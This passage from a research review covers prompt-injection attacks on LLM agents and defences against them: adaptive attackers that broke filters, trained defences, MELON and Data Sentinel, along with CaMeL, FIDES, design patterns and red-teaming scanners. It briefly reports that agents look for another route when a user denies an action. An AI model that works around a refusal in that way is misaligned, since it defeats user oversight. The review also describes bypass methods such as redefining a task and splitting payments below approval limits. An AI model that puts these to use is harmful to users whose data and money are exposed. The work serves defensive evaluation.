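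The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed their text.

### Twelve defences

The twelve defences fall into four groups. Three use prompting: Spotlighting, which marks outside text as data; prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text; and RPO, which adds optimised text to the prompt to prevent jailbreaks. Three use training: StruQ, circuit breakers, and MetaSecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model trained similarly to SecAlign. Four are filters. The other two, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on a secret that the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Most designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

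The table covers the eight defences that Nasr and colleagues tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks with planted injections. The static attack is a template that comes with the benchmark. All rows use Gemini 2.5 Pro except MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Group | Defence | Static attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
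| None | None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Prompting | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompting | Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 73% |
| Filter | Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Filter | Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Filter | Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Secret | MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

MetaSecAlign's designers reported a 2% success rate for static attacks. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, adding Spotlighting reduced the rate to 1%, but the search attack still succeeded against the combination 99% of the time.

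A static test on GPT-5 Mini would have given a useless defence a perfect score, because the benchmark's template never worked on the model even with no defence. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time under the same conditions. Spotlighting lowered that rate to 47% and PIGuard to 49%, so both may have helped somewhat, though results varied a lot between runs.

Nasr and colleagues tested the other four defences on different benchmarks. On a standard set of harmful requests, the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and the gradient attacker 96%. The reinforcement-learning attacker also succeeded 100% of the time against circuit breakers, and it beat StruQ in every case by making the model write a chosen phrase. Most of its attacks on the trained defences imitated system-level messages. The designers trained these defences against attacks prepared in advance,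 whereas the adversarial training that works for images searches for new attacks throughout training.

### Filters and secret checks

The search attacker received each filter's verdict and confidence score, so it could lower the score step by step. Many of the successful injections presented the malicious action as routine work, such as following a company rule about record-keeping. A filter strict enough to block them would also block many legitimate emails. PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but an agent using it completed barely half as many normal tasks as an undefended agent.

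Data Sentinel tests incoming text by telling a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has presumably changed what the model was doing, and the system rejects it. The designers tuned the detector against attacks optimised to fool it and reported that it missed almost none.

The reinforcement-learning attacker found text that passed this check and still changed the main task. In one test, the system was supposed to judge whether a message was positive or negative, but the attack was meant to make it judge whether the message was spam. The successful text redefined the task instead of telling the model to abandon it. The hijacked system was over 80% accurate at the attacker's task, about as accurate as a hijacked system with no defence.

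MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one to summarise the tool outputs. Let T(u, d) be the set of tool calls that the agent makes for request u and outside data d. MELON reports an injection if

T(user's request, d) ∩ T(dummy request, d) ≠ ∅,

meaning that at least one call occurs in both runs. If the assistant forwards a private file both times, the user's request can't be the reason, so the instruction probably came from the data.

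On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack got past MELON 76% of the time without any information about the defence, because some injections happened to work only in the normal run. When the attacker model was given a full description of MELON, it quickly found the obvious workaround, an instruction that applies only while the agent is doing the user's real task, and the success rate rose to 95%. Keeping the design secret would therefore have prevented only about a fifth of the attacks that succeeded with the full description.

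### People, search and the limits of the study

Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with the search attacker on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in every one. This comparison favours people, because hundreds of them may have tried a scenario that the search attempted only once. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

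These results show that the defences can fail, but not how often they would fail in everyday use. The benchmarks differ, so RPO's 98% and MELON's 95% are not comparable. The attackers received scores and other feedback that a commercial product would normally hide. Nasr and colleagues also did not limit the attackers' computing power, arguing that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of graphics chips can break it in a day.

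The tests mostly covered one defence at a time. Some combinations with MetaSecAlign were somewhat stronger. The search attack succeeded 84% of the time when MELON was added and 64% of the time with PIGuard. The tests left out defences that commit the agent to a plan before it processes outside data, because the attack could not have worked against them in most of the scenarios.

### Other tests of adaptive attackers

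Seven months earlier, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had already broken eight defences, with success rates above 50% against each. They used two small open models and matched a gradient attack to each defence. Against detectors, they minimised

α L_attack + (1 − α) L_detect,

where the first loss is small when the agent starts to call the attacker's tool and the second when the detector labels the text harmless. One detector had caught 61% of the original injections, but it caught only 1% to 10% of the adapted ones.

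A strong attack does not adequately test a defence unless it takes that defence into account. On Llama 3 8B with a paraphrasing defence, optimised strings succeeded 8% of the time, while strings designed to survive paraphrasing succeeded 54%. Zhan and colleagues needed the weights of both the agent and the defence, and they did not measure how the defences affected normal use. Nasr and colleagues' search attacker needed no weights, so their results are more relevant to closed products.

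*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at ICML, measured how much attackers gain from repeated attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, attacked one another and themselves in 21 scenarios. The attacker remembered earlier rounds, but the defender started afresh each time. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in the first round. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded against Opus in 7.9% of battles, GPT-5.4 in 9.5% and Gemini in 16.8%.

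Some of this increase could have come from repetition alone, so the researchers ran a control with the same number of attempts. Attackers won 13 of 36 battles when they could see their earlier attempts and the replies, and none when they couldn't. Memory also helped defenders in another test, where attacks succeeded 57% of the time against defenders that started afresh and 31% against those that remembered earlier rounds. The models in these tests only wrote text and had no working tools, so the rates are weak evidence of how real agents would fare.

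Newer models resist attacks better, but stronger attackers still break them. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 attacking agents that shared notes and could make 320 queries between them. The agents tried to trigger harmless but unrelated tool calls, so a model could not resist just by recognising something dangerous. Without external filters, Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 queries in 87 of 100 scenarios, but withstood all 320 in only 66. The attacking agents in that test also ran on Argon. Agents running on older Gemini models succeeded in almost none of the scenarios within 150 queries, so a test using only those agents would have made Argon look nearly immune.

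### When more attack data doesn't help

Developers often train models on the attacks they discover, but He et al. found that a stronger attacker may not lead to a better defence. They ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each tool's successful injections, and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks. The most effective of these hijacked the PISmith-trained copy on 47.5% of tasks and the RL-Hammer-trained copy on 27.5%.

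With a second model and another training method included, the larger collection of attacks gave the weaker defence in three of four set-ups. The gap was eight of the 40 test tasks in one set-up and only one or two in the others. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, explains that the team chose these tasks because simple attacks had already broken them. With so few tasks and mostly small gaps, the safer conclusion is that the extra attacks brought no reliable benefit.

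The likely reason is that an attack tool can keep earning rewards by reusing a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. Both tools encourage variety only in wording, and RL-Hammer could achieve that by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

PIPETTE, a system built by He and colleagues, gives each successful attack an extra reward of 1 − E, where E measures from 0 to 1 how well the techniques already found explain the new attack. A reworded copy with E = 0.9 earns an extra 0.1, and a mostly new technique with E = 0.2 earns an extra 0.8. Adaptive attackers with about 250 attempts per task broke at most 10% of the 40 tasks against agents trained on the resulting attacks. The trained Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more normal tasks than the original. These results are promising, but PIPETTE's designers ran the tests themselves, as the designers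 of the twelve broken defences had.

### Is it enough to raise the attacker's cost?

A defence that can be broken may still be worth having if breaking it takes more time and money than most attackers will spend. The human competition offers some support for this. For one pair of tasks on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%, so attackers would need about 250 submissions per success on average, instead of nine.

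Defences add much less work for automated attackers. When the search attack succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it took a median of 13 queries with no defence and 20 with MELON. *MetaPI* (2026), which builds injection benchmarks automatically, reports model fees of $0.32 to $0.39 per attack. A hundredfold increase would bring the fees to only about $39, which might deter a spammer but not someone trying to steal a company's files.

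Attackers can also reuse attacks that succeed. Jain, Hartmann and Li replayed successful sequences of attacks, which worked again 67% of the time on the same model but only 12% of the time on other models. An attacker who sends one injection to many users of the same product therefore needs very little effort per victim.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) gives a formal version of the cost argument for races to find software flaws. Attackers give up if

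m μ ≥ v r / c,

where m is the rate at which defenders discover flaws, μ the rate at which they repair them, v the value of a successful attack, r the attacker's search productivity and c the cost of searching. Doubling c halves what defenders need to achieve, but an AI tool that doubles r cancels the gain. Prompt injection differs because there may be no complete repair, but the same factors matter. Raising costs should help most against low-value attacks that need fresh work for each target, and least against a valuable target or an injection that works on thousands of inboxes.

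### Better tests

Nasr and colleagues recommend that designers try to break their own defences by hand, release the code, and make it easy for others to attack the system. Human testers should also know which defences are in place. Automated attacks help find weaknesses, but a defence that survives them isn't necessarily robust, and designers shouldn't make beating any particular attack their goal.

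The scoring of attacks also needs checking. In the StruQ tests, the attacker model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times. The repetition made the target likely to echo the phrase but gave no information about the defence, so Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand.

Schwinn and colleagues put more weight on comparability. They want researchers to test one type of harm at a time, use open models that others can examine, and maintain shared leaderboards. Image researchers could check a test by removing all limits on the attacker. If the attack still failed, the test was flawed, because an attacker can always replace the whole picture. This check doesn't work for language models, because automated attacks on them may fail even without limits.

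The two sets of recommendations conflict because a leaderboard needs standard attacks, and designers will tune their defences to those attacks. RobustBench lowers a defence's score when somebody finds a better attack, which is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on people continuing to attack old defences.

Evaluators should also report which techniques the attacker tried. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that even an adaptive test can overstate robustness if it omits a whole technique, and that researchers have no agreed way to decide whether two techniques are different. Pooling several attackers helps. In Jain, Hartmann and Li's tests, three attacker models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single model, although they also had three times as many battles.

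The attacker's budget matters as much as the choice of technique. In *AutoDojo* (2026), RL-Hammer and PISmith did better against nearly every defence with their full published training budgets than with a smaller budget matched to that of other attacks. Plotting success against the number of attempts would be more informative than reporting a single rate, especially if success is still rising when the test ends, as it was after 15 rounds in *Adaptive Adversaries*.

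## Limiting what a deceived system can do

Training and filters are meant to stop a model from following an attacker's instructions, but adaptive attackers often get past both. Designers can also assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and limit what it can do afterwards, mostly with ordinary software.

### Permissions, sandboxes and confirmation

Under least privilege, an old principle of computer security, a program should have only the access its task requires. For example, the software running an assistant can withhold the tool for sending email while the assistant summarises an inbox.

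A defence called Tool Filter has the model choose its tools before it processes any outside data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tool Filter cut successful injections on the AgentDojo benchmark from 152 to 20. It can't help when the attack uses a tool that the user's task also needs. Choosing early can also exclude tools that turn out to be necessary. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o completed 53% of open-ended tasks without Tool Filter but only 8% with it.

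A sandbox runs the agent in an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks. It contains the damage from malicious code, but it doesn't check the content of permitted actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent allowed to send email can still leak data in a plausible-looking message.

Developers can also have the user confirm risky actions, but people who get too many requests stop checking them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent failures and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but authorises whatever code the file contains.

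A hijacked tool makes user confirmation even weaker, because the user may approve an action without seeing all of it. This happened with the arithmetic tool that stole a private key through Cursor. Refusing may not stop an agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents look for another route when a user denies a request.

Confirmation also protects only the actions that trigger it. In tests with simulated users, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that an attacker could always split a large payment into pieces too small to need approval. A limit on the total stopped this attack completely.

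### CaMeL on one task

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never receives untrusted content, which is processed by a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into variables that the privileged model can refer to by name without seeing their contents.

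CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, adds a record of where each value came from. Suppose a user types "Send the report to the address in Bob's notes". The notes are in a shared file, where an attacker has replaced Bob's address with their own. The privileged model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

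```
notes = read_file("Bob's notes")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", notes)
report = read_file("Report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the notes, passes them to the quarantined model, and requires an answer in the form of an email address. The quarantined model returns the attacker's address. The interpreter stores each value and tags it with its source and permitted readers.

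| Variable | Content | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| notes | Text with a false address | Shared file, untrusted | The user and Bob |
| address | The attacker's address | Derived from the notes, untrusted | The user and Bob |
| report | The report | The user's own files | The user and Ana, a colleague |

Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that allows or denies the call. This policy allows the call if the recipient's address comes from a trusted source or belongs to someone who already has permission to read the report. The attacker's address meets neither condition, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user.

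The plain dual-model design has no such check and would send the report to the attacker. Willison (2025) acknowledges this flaw in the original proposal in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Both designs would stop a broader injection, such as "forward the whole inbox", because the program has no step that does this and the quarantined model can't add one.

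Bob's real address would fail the same check because Bob isn't yet a permitted reader, so CaMeL still needs user confirmation for some legitimate requests. But its confirmation prompt can be more useful than most, because the interpreter tracks where the address came from and the prompt can include that source, a shared file.

### Results on AgentDojo

*Kairos* (2026) tested CaMeL with its policies switched on. The attack success rate fell from 28.3% without a defence to 0.4%, but the share of normal tasks completed fell from 87.0% to 40.4%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which completed 29 of 97 normal tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that enforcing policies reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed to 18 of 48 with each of the two models tested, because the rules made many tasks impossible.

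These results are much less favourable than the description in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which says CaMeL maintains "comparable task performance". All three tests come from researchers who were presenting rival systems and had little reason to tune CaMeL, but all three show a large drop in task performance.

The security results are more convincing than a near-zero score from a filter would be on the same benchmark, because a filter has to recognise each attack, whereas CaMeL prevents untrusted text from adding tool calls however an attacker words it. In *Kairos*, all the remaining successful attacks were in the travel tasks. Some may not have been hijackings, since Costa and colleagues found that AgentDojo also counts attacks that only change the text of an answer.

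### Labels that follow the data

Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, developed FIDES, which uses information-flow control. Every piece of data has a label for who may read it and who could have written it. When the agent combines two pieces x and y, the label of the result follows from theirs:

readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(xy) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y).

If Ana and Bob may read x but only Ana may read y, only Ana may read a summary of both. If a stranger could have written either x or y, the summary is untrusted. One policy allows data to leave the system only if every recipient may read it. Another allows consequential actions, such as payments, only when the decision to act is based on trusted data.

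CaMeL writes its whole program in advance, while FIDES chooses one action at a time. FIDES shows its planner trusted results and hides untrusted ones in variables, so the planner can use the trusted results to choose its next action.

Suppose a user asks the system to check three emails for a meeting request and add the meeting to the calendar if there is one. A quarantined model checks the emails and can return only "yes" or "no" to the planner. A second query extracts the meeting details into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. The yes-or-no answer gives an attacker at most one bit of influence over the plan. Twenty such answers would allow up to 20 bits, or about a million combinations, so developers also need to limit the number of questions.

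Without policies, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With policies enforced, none succeeded against either. The policies therefore provide the final protection, and the variables mainly let the agent do more while they are enforced. The table gives the share of normal tasks that GPT-4o completed, and the share whose steps depend on data the agent finds along the way.

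| AgentDojo tasks | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies | Steps depend on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

FIDES averaged 50% across the four groups, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent under the same policies and 84% for the agent with no policies. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Part of the gap between FIDES and the agent with no policies therefore comes from the planner's mistakes and should shrink as models improve.

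### Design patterns and the rule of two

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
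|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Little through outside data; a user can still choose among the listed actions |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before processing outside data | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model instance checks each document and returns a restricted answer | Get one document wrongly classified |
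| Dual model | The planner handles untrusted values only by name | Change a value, such as an address |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Change values, unless a policy blocks them |
| Context minimisation | The program removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the removal |

For example, an invoice assistant using map-reduce runs a separate model instance on each file, which outputs only whether the file is an invoice. Another step then emails the files classified as invoices to the accounts department. A malicious file can be misclassified and sent, but it can't make the agent send other files.

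These patterns are meant for agents with limited jobs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to be able to offer reliable guarantees.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
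- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An email assistant can normally read mail from untrusted senders, access private data, and send messages. Its developer could restrict it to mail from trusted senders, block its access to private data, or let it send messages only to trusted recipients or after the user has checked the draft. An agent that needs all three capabilities requires human approval or some other reliable check.

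The rule is easy to apply because it covers a whole session and needs no special interpreter. But it is cruder than CaMeL, which could send the report to Ana without asking, even after the program had fetched Bob's notes. Meta intends the rule to prevent only the most serious consequences of prompt injection. It doesn't cover false statements in the agent's answer, and it can fail if users approve requests blindly.

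### What these designs do and don't guarantee

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the central guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that the agent's tool calls must follow a program determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data may affect which of the program's branches runs, but it can't add a new one. Policies can also restrict the values that reach each tool. Both protections depend on a correct interpreter and on correct labels and policies.

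The guarantee doesn't make the content true. If the user asks for a summary of an email, the quarantined model has to process the attacker's text, which may make it write a false or empty summary. A policy can stop that summary from going to the wrong person, but the user may still believe it.

Someone also has to write the policies, and rules that are too strict block ordinary work while rules that are too loose allow harmful actions. CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, which makes it awkward to express a rule about the whole task, such as that an agent must close every incident ticket it opens. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL by translating the program into a formal model and checking such rules before anything runs.

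Labels can miss information that leaks through choices. Suppose a program publicly posts "Meeting at 3" if a private file mentions a merger and "Meeting at 4" if it doesn't. Neither message contains private text, but the choice between them reveals whether the file mentions a merger. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that labels that track only data aren't always enough. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to catch these leaks, but Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a finding that its interpreter still misses some of the dependencies that cause them.

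Protecting each agent separately may not protect the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent fetched data about job applicants, a second summarised it, and a third posted the summary on Slack. The second agent included the summary, which contained a planted instruction, in its request to the third. The third treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the data to the attacker. Across five models in a multi-agent version of the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without the CaMeL defence and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. Sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels reduced the success rate to zero.

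Tasks whose plan depends on untrusted data are a more basic problem. If the user says "work through the checklist Anna sent me", the system can't write the program until it has processed the checklist. Li and colleagues tested CaMeL with four models on 60 tasks that all required changing the plan along the way, and it completed none of them with any model. Its attack success rate was also zero, but this is weak evidence of security because the agent completed no tasks.

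Such tasks are rarer in AgentDojo. Li and colleagues count 6 out of 97, while Costa and colleagues' classification implies about 20. The counts may differ because a program written in advance can handle some of these tasks with a branch. Real users often leave the details to the agent, and *AutoDojo* found that injections succeeded much more often when the user's request didn't specify what action to take.

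None of this prevents jailbreaks. CaMeL trusts the user's request, so its interpreter won't block a request for a phishing site. It also trusts any text the user pastes into the request, even if that text comes from an untrusted source. A developer would still need safety training and filters against misuse.

### Agents that work from screenshots

Planning ahead is harder for an agent that clicks and types in ordinary applications, because it normally looks at the screen before each step. Instructions visible in a screenshot can also hijack it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) extended CaMeL to such agents.

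Without seeing the screen, the planner writes a program with branches for situations it expects, such as a cookie banner or a failed click. While the program runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen and finds buttons. Another quarantined model checks a prediction, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and returns true or false. The interpreter then follows the matching branch. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks.

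Foerster and colleagues tested this on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. They used 109 tasks that an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without the defence. The defended agent completed 31 (28%) on its first try and 62 (57%) within five tries. They emphasise the 57%, but a user would need a way to tell which attempt had worked, and a failed attempt might already have changed something.

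The planning method still made a large difference. Of 60 tasks that a smaller agent could do undefended, the basic version of CaMeL completed 11 within three tries and the improved version completed 35. A version based on FIDES, which has to run its planner again at every step, did about as well but used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, compared with 1.9 times for CaMeL.

The guarantee is also less useful when an agent works by clicking on a screen. An attacker can't add a new action, but can trick the vision model into choosing the wrong branch or the wrong place to click. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program already contained a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

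A policy for a "send email" tool can check the recipient, but the position of a click doesn't show whether it will log in, delete a file or open a malicious page. Foerster and colleagues therefore tried probabilistic checks. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code caught simple fake banners but missed those whose code also imitated a cookie notice. Checking with a second vision model also failed to stop an attack that used optimised pixels.

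*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a compromise in which the planner sees screenshots with every untrusted region blacked out. It can still see and use the browser's own controls, and a quarantined model answers its questions about the blacked-out regions. The planner gets more information than it would without screenshots, but the method's safety depends on labelling every region correctly.

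### What commercial agents have adopted

Commercial agents mostly use permissions, sandboxes and confirmation. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets users set rules that allow an action, deny it or require confirmation, according to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). It also has a sandbox and an "auto mode", in which software reviews actions in place of the user. In one benchmark, such reviewers missed some attempts to exceed the agent's permissions when the user's request was ambiguous.

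A sandbox can reduce approval fatigue, because the agent doesn't need to ask about actions that stay inside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, and reports that OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot also use sandboxes. Copilot's command-line tool also lets users grant permission for a whole session. Both this tool and the code editor Cursor have modes that skip approval entirely, which is convenient but removes the protection approval provides.

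The dual-model designs seem to have had less commercial use. Google and Microsoft have published code for CaMeL and FIDES, but these accounts of commercial agents describe no product whose planner is shielded from untrusted content. One reason may be that agents built this way complete fewer tasks, and customers notice failed tasks sooner than prevented attacks.

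## Testing tools, standards and rules

A team securing an email assistant can download several free tools that attack a model and count how often the attacks succeed. The oldest were built for classifiers and can't do much with a chatbot. Newer tools send prompts to chatbots and agents, but their results depend heavily on which attacks they include and how they detect a successful attack.

### Toolkits for classifiers

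The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) covers more than the other older toolkits. LF AI & Data's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20* lists four threats: evasion, poisoning, extraction (copying a model by querying it) and inference (learning about its training data). ART's documentation names dozens of evasion attacks, including projected gradient descent (PGD) and several attacks on speech recognition. The toolkit's defences include adversarial training, JPEG compression and randomised smoothing.

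To use ART, a developer wraps the model in an object through which the library gets predictions and gradients. For a PyTorch classifier, the wrapper needs a loss function, the input shape and the number of classes. Foolbox, a smaller library that contains only attacks, works similarly. In the example from Ecosyste.ms' *Foolbox Native*, the developer supplies a wrapped model, the range of its pixel values, some images, their correct labels and a list of values for ε. Foolbox returns the altered images and reports which ones fooled the model. This interface builds in most of the assumptions behind the classical defences, including that every input has a correct label.

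CleverHans is the third well-known library of this kind. Its tutorials demonstrate attacks on classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, according to *CleverHans* by Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects. Neither CleverHans nor Foolbox had received new code in the year before the site last checked. The attacks still work, since PGD has not changed, but a team may have to fix incompatibilities with current software.

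ART is still under development, though mostly for other kinds of model. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* lists a robustness score that uses generative models and support for newer object detectors. Yee's (2025) catalogue of testing tools includes language models in ART's scope, but ART's list of attacks contains no jailbreaks or prompt injections.

These libraries can still help with one part of a multimodal system. An image encoder is an ordinary neural network, so a team that has its weights could use PGD to look for adversarial illusions. The team would have to write the loss function itself, and it couldn't use PGD this way on a closed model.

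### Scanners and harnesses

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides the newer tools roughly into benchmarks and harnesses. A benchmark comes with its own attacks and is quick to run. A harness provides the software for running tests, but the team has to supply the attacks and often some code.

NVIDIA's garak is mostly a benchmark. Its probes send prompts designed to make a system fail, collecting five answers to each by default, and its detectors check those answers. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the tool has more than 190 probes, some of which adapt to the target's answers. However, the probes for pictures, sound and agents are switched off in a standard scan, so a team could scan a multimodal assistant and test only text.

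Switching on garak's two picture probes adds little, because both are versions of FigStep, a 2023 attack that prints a forbidden request as a list in an image. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o resisted FigStep but not mirror writing, so it could pass both probes and still be easy to jailbreak with a picture.

In garak's agent probe, an attacking model analyses each of the agent's tools, writes an exploit, and revises it after each failure, with five attempts per tool by default. Each attempt starts a new conversation, so the probe doesn't test gradual escalation. It also sends prompts directly to the agent, as a user would, so it poorly simulates an attack that arrives in a stranger's email. A separate group of probes hides instructions inside documents.

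Microsoft's PyRIT is closer to a harness and is stronger on long conversations. Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* explains that an attacking model writes each message in response to the target's last answer, until a scorer reports success or the conversation reaches a limit. PyRIT's "converters" can turn a text prompt into sound, a picture or a video. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) counts automated testing and multi-turn conversations among its strengths. (Red-teaming means attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses.)

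Inspect, from UK AISI, is a general harness for testing models. It handles text, pictures, sound, video and tools, but the team has to write its own tests or take them from a separate collection, which includes AgentDojo. UK AISI describes how a scorer can examine the sandbox after a test. This is Inspect's main advantage for the email assistant, because the scorer can check whether the private file was sent, and nobody has to judge an answer's wording.

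Promptfoo suits teams with less time to write code. Yee counts more than 50 ready-made plugins, each for a different weakness, and praises the tool's documentation and visual reports. Promptfoo's *Audio Jailbreaking* describes a simple test that converts a text prompt into speech. The test can show whether a spoken request gets past a text filter, but it doesn't cover attacks in which someone talks over the user or plays commands through ultrasound.

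Meta's CyberSecEval is a fixed set of tests that mainly measure whether a model writes insecure code or helps with cyberattacks. It also includes prompt injections, and its third version added injections in images.

The table compares the tools' documented features. "Own tests" means the tool can run such a test if the team supplies it, and a dash marks a gap.

| Threat | ART | CleverHans, Foolbox | garak | PyRIT | Inspect | CyberSecEval | Promptfoo |
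|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures optimised with gradients | Built in | Built in | — | — | — | — | — |
| Sounds optimised with gradients | Built in | Own tests | — | — | — | — | — |
| Poisoned training data | Built in | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| Jailbreaks in one message | — | — | Built in | Built in | Own tests | Built in | Built in |
| Jailbreaks over several messages | — | — | Built in | Built in | Own tests | — | Built in |
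| Instructions written in pictures | — | — | Off by default | Built in | Own tests | Built in | Built in |
| Spoken instructions | — | — | Off by default | Built in | Own tests | — | Built in |
| Injection through outside content | — | — | Built in | Built in | Own tests | Built in | Built in |
| Misuse of an agent's tools | — | — | Off by default | Own tests | Own tests | — | Built in |
| Safeguards removed from the weights | — | — | — | — | — | — | — |

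The old and new tools barely overlap. A team that wants to test a multimodal model against both optimised pictures and written instructions needs at least two tools, and probably some code to connect the picture-testing tool to a language model. ART's poisoning tests were also designed for classifiers, so they don't cover models trained on web text. For the last row, a team that publishes its model's weights could use TamperBench, a set of tampering attacks by Hossain and colleagues.

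A filled cell can mean very little, as garak's picture probes show. The tools also make far fewer attempts than a determined attacker would. Nasr and colleagues' search attacker could make up to 800 queries, while garak makes five attempts per tool. Teams can raise such limits, but every extra attempt costs money.

Testing the model alone is no substitute for testing the whole assistant. *AJAR* (2026) ran three multi-turn attacks against a target with and without tools. When the target had tools, the success rate of Crescendo, which escalates gradually, fell from 91% to 78%, and that of X-Teaming fell from 76% to 55.5%. ActorAttack's rose from 51% to 56%. Tools can make an attack easier or harder, so a team can't adjust its chatbot results by a fixed amount to estimate how the assistant will perform.

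### Four scanners on the same models

Tools that test for the same threat can give very different results. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compares garak, PyRIT, CyberSecEval and another scanner, Giskard, on four models, using about 5,000 prompts in all. The table gives the jailbreak results each scanner reported for GPT-4o.

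| Scanner | Jailbreak prompts | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 49% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 8% |

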